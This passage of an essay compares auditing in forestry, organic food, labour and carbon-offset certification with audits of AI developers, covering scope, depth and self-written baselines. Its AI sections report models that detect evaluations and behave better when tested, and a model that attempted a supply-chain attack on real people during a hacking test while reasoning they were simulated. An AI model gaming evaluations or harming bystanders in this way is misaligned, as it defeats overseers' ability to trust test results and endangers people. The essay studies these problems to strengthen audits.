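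True leakage rates are hard to establish and vary widely. *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) modelled American forest projects and found rates from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the activity and region. California's forest offset programme assumed 20% for reduced logging. Haya (2019) argued in *The California Air Resources Board's U.S. Forest Offset Protocol Underestimates Leakage* that research supported a rate nearer 80%. She also objected that projects received credits early for logging less, while the programme deducted leakage over a century. She estimated that 82% of the credits she examined probably did not represent real reductions. The state regulator disputed her analysis.

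Auditors can look for activity shifting by monitoring a belt of forest around the project, as some of Verra's methods require. This monitoring does not detect market leakage, because nobody can trace the felling of a particular tree in another region to the project. Verra also does not require projects to count leakage in other countries, although timber is traded internationally.

### Why schemes allow partial scope

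If a label covered only whole companies and physically separate products, many small producers could not use it. Suppose a small mill buys 30 tonnes of certified cocoa a year, and a separate store and production line would cost it $60,000 a year. That would add $2,000 to the cost of each certified tonne, and the mill would probably stop buying certified cocoa. Rainforest Alliance argues similarly that money companies save on separation can go to farmers instead. Fairtrade defends mass balance as a way for poor farmers to sell more of their crop on Fairtrade terms.

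A company with 20 forests may likewise need years to bring them all up to standard, and it might not start if it had to certify them all at once. PEFC says it designed partial certification to allow this kind of gradual transition. That defence is strongest when the company has to extend the certificate over time. IFP's excluded land can never qualify under the present cut-off date, so its partial certificate isn't a step towards a complete one.

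A certificate that covers only part of a product or company does less harm when buyers can see what it leaves out and the scheme sets minimum standards for that part. The arrow on Fairtrade cocoa is a modest attempt to show buyers the limits. FSC's controlled wood rules and Policy for Association set minimum standards for what its certificates don't cover.

### A process, a model, a product or a company

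An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, and the company decides which of its activities, products and locations that system includes. The company must record this choice in a scope statement, which the certifier uses to plan the audit. When Amazon Web Services announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it named the four services in scope: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, could not rely on the certificate for that service. A sales page may show a certification logo without listing the services covered.

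HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, is an early example of the problem. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Engler (2021), who had read the audit report, objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* that the audit covered one narrow use, not the products that had drawn the most criticism. The announcement could therefore be misleading even if the audit was accurate, much as a certificate for the well-managed part of a forest can mislead people about the rest.

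An audit's scope may be narrow because of limited access rather than the developer's choice. When Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021, they covered a single product because they could not get access to its other tools. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites this example in a review of audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, including the data coming in, the software that connects the parts, and the people who act on the output.

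Davis and colleagues started with 4,259 documents, including more than 1,400 duplicates, and found 58 that treated this integration as a central part of an audit. About two thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The searches ended in November 2024, so they missed the schemes of 2025 and 2026. They probably also missed many commercial audits because they covered mainly academic databases.

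Even some of these 58 documents presented measurements of a model as findings about a system. One audit of tools for classifying melanoma measured only model performance, such as how many cancers a tool caught. A hospital also needs to know whether the tool works with its cameras, which may differ from those that took the test images, and whether its doctors will ignore the tool's warnings or trust it too much. When one company's general-purpose model ran inside another's product, auditors usually assessed the two separately. Hardly anyone checked the connection between them, which a chain-of-custody auditor would check first.

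SB 813, like AB 1405, ties a covered AI audit to compliance with California law (text on GovBuddy), so the audit's scope depends on what other state laws require. For example, California requires clinics to include a disclaimer when generative AI writes messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional reviews the messages. A covered audit could confirm that a clinic's software adds the disclaimer every time without checking whether the medical advice is correct. A clinic that advertised "a state-recognised AI audit" would encourage patients to assume that the advice had been checked.

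An IVO could do a broader assessment if a client wanted one, since SB 813 does not require IVOs to check compliance with state law in order to register. But the client would negotiate the scope, and outsiders might never see the report that describes it.

Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover the whole organisation. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's software, hardware and governance together, because testing one component can be misleading about the whole. An individual audit could focus on one area if other audits covered the rest. Because an AAL-1 audit deals mainly with one system, a developer could hold AAL-1 for its safest product for some time before anyone examined the rest of the company.

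Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 seems to have a counterpart to FSC's Policy for Association. A developer could keep a certificate for a carefully tested customer-service agent while selling an unsafe agent under another name. Users refused by the certified agent could also turn to an uncertified product from the same developer, a kind of leakage. The Illinois Act leaves less room for this because its audit covers the developer rather than a chosen product.

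### After an update and before release

Forests change slowly enough for a yearly visit to make sense, but AI developers can replace a model overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as expired once an important assumption no longer holds. Automated monitoring would track rapid changes, a new release or serious incident would prompt a further review, and deeper audits would cover slower-changing matters such as safety culture.

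Existing schemes are less demanding. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't lapse when a developer replaces a model. The developer has to manage the change through its own procedures, and an auditor may review how it did so at the next yearly visit. AIUC-1 tests are quarterly, so a new version could run for up to three months while relying on the old version's results.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This spares providers from repeating the assessment after every small adjustment, but it gives them a reason to describe planned changes as broadly as the assessor will accept. SB 813 contains no rule on updates, although the California agency could add one to its criteria for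 IVOs.

Internal use before release is another gap. A developer may let a new model write code or run experiments for months before customers see it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could damage the company's systems. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Providers that follow the EU code of practice must have a model report ready by the time the model reaches the market, but the risks from internal use arise before then.

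SB 813 directs the agency to judge IVOs by their work on systems "in operation", which may or may not cover a model that only the developer's staff use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 may settle part of the question, because it requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. An audit of the controls needed for that law would have to cover the company's internal use of a model before its release.

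| Scheme | What the result covers | After a model update | Internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for the activities in the scope statement | Certificate stays valid; yearly audit | Only if the scope statement includes it |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and its maker's controls | Certificate stays valid; tests every quarter | Not the focus |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | One AI system | New assessment after a substantial modification | Development and testing excluded |
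| EU code of practice | One general-purpose model | Provider updates its report when its risk assessment no longer holds | Report due by market release |
| Illinois Act | Developer's compliance with the Act | Next yearly audit | Depends on the Act's duties |
| California covered AI audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | No rule in SB 813 | Where another state law covers it |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Mainly one system at AAL-1, more of the company at higher levels | Findings expire when key assumptions fail | Included in the proposal |

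### When employers decide whether the law applies

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software.

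The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters read a candidate's score alongside a CV and an interview report may conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to publish that reasoning or send it to the city.

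*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no report might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider could not tell which. The study calls this ambiguity "null compliance".

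Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. American regulators often treat a lower ratio as a warning sign of discrimination. Auditors calculate the ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that saw a bad result could also have decided that its tool was exempt and published nothing.

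In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential noncompliance.

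So weak enforcement explains part of the silence. The word "potential" still matters, because even better inspectors would need to know which tools a company uses and how much weight its recruiters give them. The city could require employers to register every hiring tool and give a reason for each one they consider exempt. Inspectors could then tell employers that have no tool from those that consider their tool exempt.

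## How closely the auditor looks

Two auditors can apply the same standard to the same forest and disagree because one looked harder. SCS accepted HVP's drone search for rainforest, while ASI wanted an ecologist to check the gullies on foot. Audit depth is how much evidence an auditor gathers first-hand, and how much access, time and freedom to arrive unannounced the auditor has. On a tea estate, an auditor can read the spraying records or test the leaves, and can give two weeks' notice or none. The visit may last a morning or a week and cover a few fields or all of them. The auditor can interview the pickers alone or with a supervisor nearby. A deeper audit nearly always costs more, and cheats learn where auditors usually stop looking.

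### Ordinary grain with organic papers

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, ran what prosecutors called the largest organic fraud in American history. Between 2010 and 2017 his company sold at least $142 million of grain, most of which he falsely described as organic. Prosecutors put the volume at more than 11.5 million bushels. In 2016 he accounted for about 7% of the corn and 8% of the soybeans that American growers sold as organic. Much of the grain became feed for animals whose meat also carried the organic label.

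Constant had certified fields in Missouri and Nebraska, so he could show buyers a genuine certificate. He used it to sell grain from uncertified land and grain from certified fields that growers had sprayed with prohibited chemicals. The certificate showed buyers that Constant was allowed to grow organic grain, but not whether a particular truckload was organic.

Comparing Constant's certified acreage with his total sales could have exposed him, but the organic rules of the time did not explicitly require that comparison. At 120 bushels an acre, a plausible yield for organic corn, growing 11.5 million bushels over eight seasons would take about 12,000 acres every year, and soybeans would take far more. Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison, and he killed himself a few days later. Three Nebraska farmers who had grown grain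 for the scheme also received prison sentences.

The same thing could happen with imports. In May 2017 the *Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of soybeans that had been fumigated and priced as an ordinary crop when they left Ukraine. They travelled through Turkey, and when they reached California their paperwork described them as organic. The change added about $4 million to their value, or almost $7 a bushel. The American importer said it might have received false documents, but customers already had more than half of the cargo. The newspaper also found two shipments of corn with similar problems.

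That September, USDA's inspector general reported that the department could not give reasonable assurance that anyone was reviewing the required organic documents at American ports. Some organic produce was fumigated with prohibited substances on arrival but kept its label.

### Checking quantities as well as fields

USDA's 2023 enforcement rule, which companies have had to follow since March 2024, targets these two frauds. Most brokers and traders now need certification, whereas many could previously trade organic grain without inspection. The exporter's certifier must also issue an electronic certificate stating the quantity of each organic import, so customs data can show whether a foreign company is exporting more than it could have produced.

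At yearly inspections, certifiers must also check that the organic goods a company grew or bought could account for what it sold. USDA calls this a mass-balance audit, but it is different from the mass-balance rule that lets chocolate makers mix certified and uncertified cocoa. In a traceability audit, the inspector follows a product back towards the farm. Certifiers must share information about suspicious suppliers, because one certifier may have the purchase records and another the sales records.

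The rule also requires each certifier to make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the operations it certifies every year. If the certifier picked at random, a fraudster who operated for eight years, as Constant did, would have about a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one surprise visit. Certifiers can raise the odds by choosing suspicious operations. But the quantity checks are probably more effective against this kind of fraud, since they happen at every yearly inspection and a farmer can't hide the size of a field. They are less effective when several companies forge matching records.

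### Labour audits on cocoa and tea farms

Auditors can't detect labour abuse by adding up quantities, as they can with surplus grain. A child who carries cocoa pods on Saturday may be at school when the auditor comes on Tuesday, and a tea picker may deny that the estate withholds wages if her manager can find out what she said.

*The Global Business of Forced Labour* (2018), by the political scientist Genevieve LeBaron, draws on a survey of more than 1,000 tea workers in India and cocoa workers in Ghana, and on in-depth interviews with over 120 people. Tea workers described unpaid wages, debt, threats and violence, and certified plantations treated them little better than uncertified ones. Some said managers had told them to follow the rules during the yearly audit and go back to breaking them the next day. An auditor who accurately recorded what happened on audit day would have reported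 compliance. The study cannot show how the certified plantations would have treated workers without certification, because companies did not adopt it at random.

Cocoa farms are harder still to audit because they are remote and numerous. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that inspectors of certified cocoa typically visited fewer than one farm in ten, and that farmers knew they were coming. Auditors still sometimes find child labour. The BBC reported in 2010 that Kuapa Kokoo, a Ghanaian cooperative that supplied Fairtrade cocoa, had suspended 7 of 33 farming communities in 2009 over the worst forms of child labour.

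Fairtrade consistently says that no certification system can guarantee a product is free of child labour, but that it acts to protect children when it finds a breach. In 2015, BBC reporters found children working and families living in squalor on Assam tea estates, some of them certified by the Rainforest Alliance. A Rainforest Alliance director accepted that a yearly inspection could not ensure compliance all year round. Both organisations were honest about these limits, but they claimed much less than shoppers take the logos to mean.

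Under its 2020 standard, Rainforest Alliance no longer automatically withdraws a farm group's certificate when someone finds child labour. The group must instead look for cases, help the children and address the causes. The reasoning is that a farmer who expects expulsion will hide the child. That seems right, although the policy means that a labelled chocolate bar can come from a group that is still dealing with known cases.

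Private access to workers matters at least as much as surprise. In 2023 more than 70 women told the BBC that supervisors had sexually abused them on Kenyan tea estates that Unilever and James Finlay had run for years. Unilever's estate at Kericho had held a Rainforest Alliance certificate since 2007. The BBC's undercover reporter applied for a job and experienced the abuse herself. Few auditors could go undercover, but they can meet workers away from the estate and send women to interview women. All-male teams reported fewer violations in the supply-chain audits that Short and colleagues studied, as one would expect if some workers tell them less.

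### The odds of visiting a cheat

Small cocoa, coffee and tea farmers usually cannot afford their own certificates, so they get one as a group. The group employs internal inspectors who visit every member, and the outside certifier revisits a sample to check the inspectors' work.

Suppose a group has 400 farms, 20 of them cheat, and the certifier picks 20 to inspect at random. The chance that the first farm picked is honest is 380 in 400, the chance that the next is honest too is 379 in 399, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives the chance of missing every cheat:

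(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (361/381) ≈ 0.35

The certifier has about a 65% chance of visiting at least one cheating farm, but a visit may not expose the cheating. If inspectors spot it on half the cheating farms they visit, the chance of catching anybody falls to about 40%. If farmers get enough warning to hide the sprayer and send the children away, so that inspectors spot cheating on only one in ten of those farms, the chance falls to about 10%.

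| Farms inspected out of 400 | Chance of visiting at least one of 20 cheats | Chance of catching one if half of such visits succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the EU minimum | 65% | 40% |
| 28, the US minimum | 77% | 51% |
| 55 | 95% | 76% |

Increasing the number of visits from 20 to 55 nearly triples the cost and raises the chance of catching a cheat from 40% to 76%. Keeping to 20 visits but making each thorough enough to expose every cheat raises the chance to 65%, and may well cost less than adding visits. Neither change helps much if the group's manager chooses which farms the auditor visits.

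The EU's organic rules set the minimum in the table. Every year, a certifier must reinspect at least 5% of a group's members, and never fewer than ten, and must take samples for testing from 2%. At least 10% of a certifier's yearly inspections must be unannounced. A group can have no more than 2,000 members, all of them small farmers by the law's definition. Under earlier guidance, certifiers of groups outside Europe could start from the square root of the membership when deciding how many farms to visit. For a cooperative of 10,000 farms, that came to 100 visits, or 1%. The same farmers must now form at least five groups, and the certifier must make at least 500 visits.

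American rules still use a square root to set how many of a group's *n* members the certifier must visit. The minimum is 1.4 × √*n* or 2% of the members, whichever is higher, and the certifier must visit every member it considers high-risk. The high-risk requirement could matter more than the formula, since a certifier that knows which farms sold implausibly large harvests can visit those farms instead of relying on chance to select them.

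EU authorities must withdraw the certificate from all of a group's members if its internal inspectors failed to detect or deal with cheating and this affects the integrity of the group's organic products. Honest farmers therefore have good reason to report a cheating neighbour early, but also to keep quiet once the certifier is on the way.

### What an AI auditor can reach

An AI auditor's shallowest option is to read only what the developer has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments but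 not test results that the company left out.

Querying the model is a first-hand but narrow check. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues describe what it misses. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can then search for harmful behaviour far more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether its refusals are hiding a dangerous ability. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. At the time, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

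Sampling limits the black-box tester just as it limits the farm inspector. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who runs 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to run about 30,000. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internals may be able to find the problem without seeing one of these rare conversations.

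Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which are largely a scale of audit depth, and estimate the cost of each level with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time | What the auditor can reach | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through queries, some with safety filters off; selected documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
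| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million a year |
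| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware and facilities, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million a year |

The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence the system could "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to check whether the developer ran them as described, which is a more limited form of the Gujarat backchecks. The auditor also confirms that the model tested is the one customers use. Without that check, a developer could submit its best-behaved version, much as Constant could show an inspector his best field.

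At the higher levels, auditors would add up computing power much as organic inspectors now add up grain. Suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, but it declares only 70 units of training, testing and customer service. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 30, which might have gone to an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it hard to do well. At lower levels, auditors will probably have to take a developer's figures on trust.

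Regular unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out. Organic certifiers already make them on much smaller budgets. The difference is partly practical, because an outsider can't walk into a data centre full of confidential information the way an inspector can walk onto a farm. Still, a developer could agree to let its auditor see any record or interview anyone on a day's notice. This would cost little and wouldn't require the cryptography that AAL-4 needs.

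Testers have often had little time as well. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The EU code of practice has since set a benchmark of at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is longer than those testers were given but would still have been too short to find the capabilities that took two months to discover in GPT-4.

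Access has improved faster. For a month from 16 February 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, the unedited text a model produces as it works through a problem. No certificate on the market requires anything comparable. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to test a model at all. AIUC-1's testers do attack the agent, but on a quarterly schedule that the developer knows. Under California's SB 813, the depth of examination depends on the methods each IVO proposes.

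### Models that suspect a test

Engineers at Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and clean up their exhaust until it ended. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety tests proof against deception. Even without a dishonest engineer, an AI model can detect that a scenario looks artificial, perhaps because the company in it has an odd name or the incriminating file is too easy to find, and then behave better than it otherwise would. The effect on the audit is much the same as when a plantation manager hears about a visit in advance.

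*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. For that model, nearly all of these evaluations were therefore comparable to audit visits announced in advance.

UK AISI's wider concern is monitorability, or how well a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and reasoning. In May, the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight could deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening,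 some faster than the institute had anticipated.

A model may behave the same even when it suspects it is being tested, just as some organic farmers work the same way whether or not the inspector is there. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency and allows the model to say that it thinks it is in a test. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the suspicion changes the result, and there is less evidence on that.

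cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, goes through the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a judge score whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. This was so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. It is a fair complaint, because the 43% tells readers to discount the results without telling them how far.

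The size of the effect matters because it changes how much an auditor can learn from a pass. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that a safe model always passes the test, and that an unsafe one passes 20% of the time if it suspects nothing. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe drops to about 5%. If suspicion lets the unsafe model pass 90% of the time, the chance drops only to about 18%, so the auditor learns almost nothing.

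By contrast, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat a failed test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Banned pesticide in a barn would likewise count against a farmer who knew the inspector was coming. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model frequently reasoned that these people were simulated. The investigation recreated the situation and found that the model's justifications for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers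 gave similar results.

Auditors can make a test more like a surprise visit by building scenarios from records of real use or, subject to privacy rules, by examining how the model behaved with actual customers. With access to the model's internals, they can also suppress the activity associated with suspecting a test and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw misbehaviour increase in some cases. An auditor with only black-box access cannot run that experiment, so growing test awareness makes AAL-1 audits less useful than they were when Brundage and colleagues described them.

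### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who is always on site doesn't need to make surprise visits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The arrangement began the next month with METR. Six of the group's staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand about its systems, and also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

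Working inside the company gives evaluators much more access than a few weeks of queries. They can talk to the engineers who ran a test and examine models that customers have never seen. But the company can usually see what they do on its computers. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the auditor's tests. Like tea pickers, staff may also prefer to report awkward matters away from where they work.

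The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

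That table is a safeguard, because readers at least know how much was redacted. They still can't judge the redacted evidence, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Deep access conflicts with full publication here, because a developer will show more to people who can't repeat it. Outsiders then have to rely on the auditor's judgement and independence rather than on the evidence.

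Critics doubt METR's independence. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the placement began, answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. It also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Six people can't examine everything in a company of thousands. Revocation is the more serious problem, because a bank can't send its supervisors home after a critical report. However, METR's disclosure of how much Anthropic had redacted was unflattering to its host.

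A California bill would take the decision away from developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would put state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

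If the state assigned evaluators, that would answer the objection about revocation and stop developers from picking the evaluators they found most agreeable. But six people from a state agency could be just as overstretched as six from METR, and they might start to see things as their hosts do. Banking provides a precedent for this arrangement, but its examiners have had the second problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision for the New York Federal Reserve and found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they worked in. Rotating the evaluators would help prevent this, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes placing them inside worthwhile.

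## Baselines and targets written by the applicant

FSC wrote the forest rules that SCS applied to HVP. Carbon projects and frontier AI developers have more influence over the standards they are audited against. The developer of a carbon project often writes its baseline, which is a prediction of what would have happened without the project. California requires large AI developers to write the safety frameworks they must then follow. If an applicant sets its target in its own favour, even an auditor who works in the applicant's office may confirm something of little value.

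### The credit formula

A carbon credit should represent a reduction that would not have happened without the money from selling credits. Offset specialists call this additionality. A landowner who never intended to log a hillside adds nothing by promising to leave it alone. The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

Leakage is the emissions a project pushes elsewhere. No auditor can measure the baseline, and many methods leave the developer to estimate it.

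Suppose a developer predicts that, without its project, farmers and loggers would clear 300 hectares of the project's forest every year. Satellite images show that 80 hectares disappear, while similar forest under the same pressure loses 100. Ignoring leakage, the developer gets credit for saving 220 hectares when the project saved 20. If clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer can sell 88,000 credits a year, of which only 8,000 represent real reductions.

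An auditor can check every boundary and honestly and accurately confirm the loss of 80 hectares, but 80,000 of the credits are still false because the baseline is wrong by 200 hectares. Better measurement would hardly help, since misreading 80 hectares as 90 changes the result by only 10.

### Forests that were in less danger than projects predicted

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the baselines of 27 Verra-certified forest-protection projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had faced similar pressure and had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They used later forest loss in that mix to estimate what the site would have lost without the project. They dropped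 sites without a good match, which left 26.

Only six of the 26 sites showed evidence of having reduced deforestation. Peru did best, with significant reductions at half of its sites, while the sites in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia showed none. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for West and colleagues to calculate their credits. These projects expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimate that 5.5 million of those, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

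Some of the inflation may have been unintentional. Developers often projected past deforestation forward, and Verra's rules typically fixed a baseline for ten years, so the baseline stayed high even if the threat of deforestation faded. West and colleagues list deliberate inflation as a third possible cause, but their method can't separate it from bad forecasting.

Verra disputed the claim that many of its credits were worthless and questioned the study's methods, but accepted that there was room for improvement, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Mitchard and colleagues argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) that the study relied on poor deforestation data and badly matched controls. Edward Mitchard co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, so he has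 a commercial interest in the dispute, but his objection about matching is serious. West and colleagues estimated that the average Peruvian project saved 686 hectares a year using one method of choosing control areas and 1,269 using another.

Even the higher figure is far below the 3,661 hectares a year that the average Peruvian baseline predicted would be lost. A more favourable 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that project sites lost 0.2% of their forest a year, while matched areas lost 0.4%. On that evidence the projects halved deforestation, but they had claimed a much larger reduction. The dispute is mostly about how much they exaggerated.

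### A regulator's average that owners could exploit

In California's forest offset programme, the regulator rather than the developer sets part of the baseline. A forest owner gets credits at the start for storing more carbon than the forest would hold, on average, over a century of baseline logging. The owner models that logging but can't assume it would reduce carbon below a regional average, which the regulator calculates from federal survey data.

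Badgley, Freeman and colleagues found in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022) that 89% of projects had baselines within 5% of the regional average. The average therefore largely determined how many credits an owner received, and it combined very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, the regional average for mixed conifers was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but projects clustered in the wetter western part, where these forests averaged 150.5. An owner of 10,000 acres with that western average could earn about 287,000 credits, before deductions, without changing anything.

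Owners know their forests better than the regulator does, so they enrol the ones that the rule over-credits. Economists call this adverse selection. In New Mexico, the rules let a project made up mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrol in a pinyon and juniper category with a regional average of zero. The project earned 4.4 million credits, and Badgley and colleagues estimate that none of them represented a real reduction.

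Researchers recalculated the averages for 65 projects by comparing each one with forests of similar species. They estimated that 30.0 million of the 102.1 million credits were excess, or 29.4%, with a range of about 20% to 38%. A few projects had received too few credits. The estimate covers only errors in the averages and assumes that owners would otherwise have logged as heavily as in their baselines, so the true excess could be larger.

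The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, rejected the criticism and defended its rules as the product of scientific and public review. Broad averages are more precise because narrow categories contain fewer survey plots. One Alaskan category had only 79 plots, even though the regulator had issued more than 9.5 million credits based on it. But greater precision doesn't correct the number of credits if the average is taken from the wrong forests.

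### Cookstoves and wind farms

Cookstove projects give or sell households stoves that burn less wood. Most projects can't meter every stove, so they ask households whether they use theirs. Under one UN method, the default survey asks whether a household used the new stove in the past week or month. If the household says yes, the project earns credits as if the stove had been used all the time for one or two years, with a discount if the household says it also uses its old stove. The interviewer works for the developer, and people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

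*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries, replacing survey answers with results from independent studies of similar projects.

| | Projects' reports | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
| Meals for which households also used the old stove | 2% | 68% |

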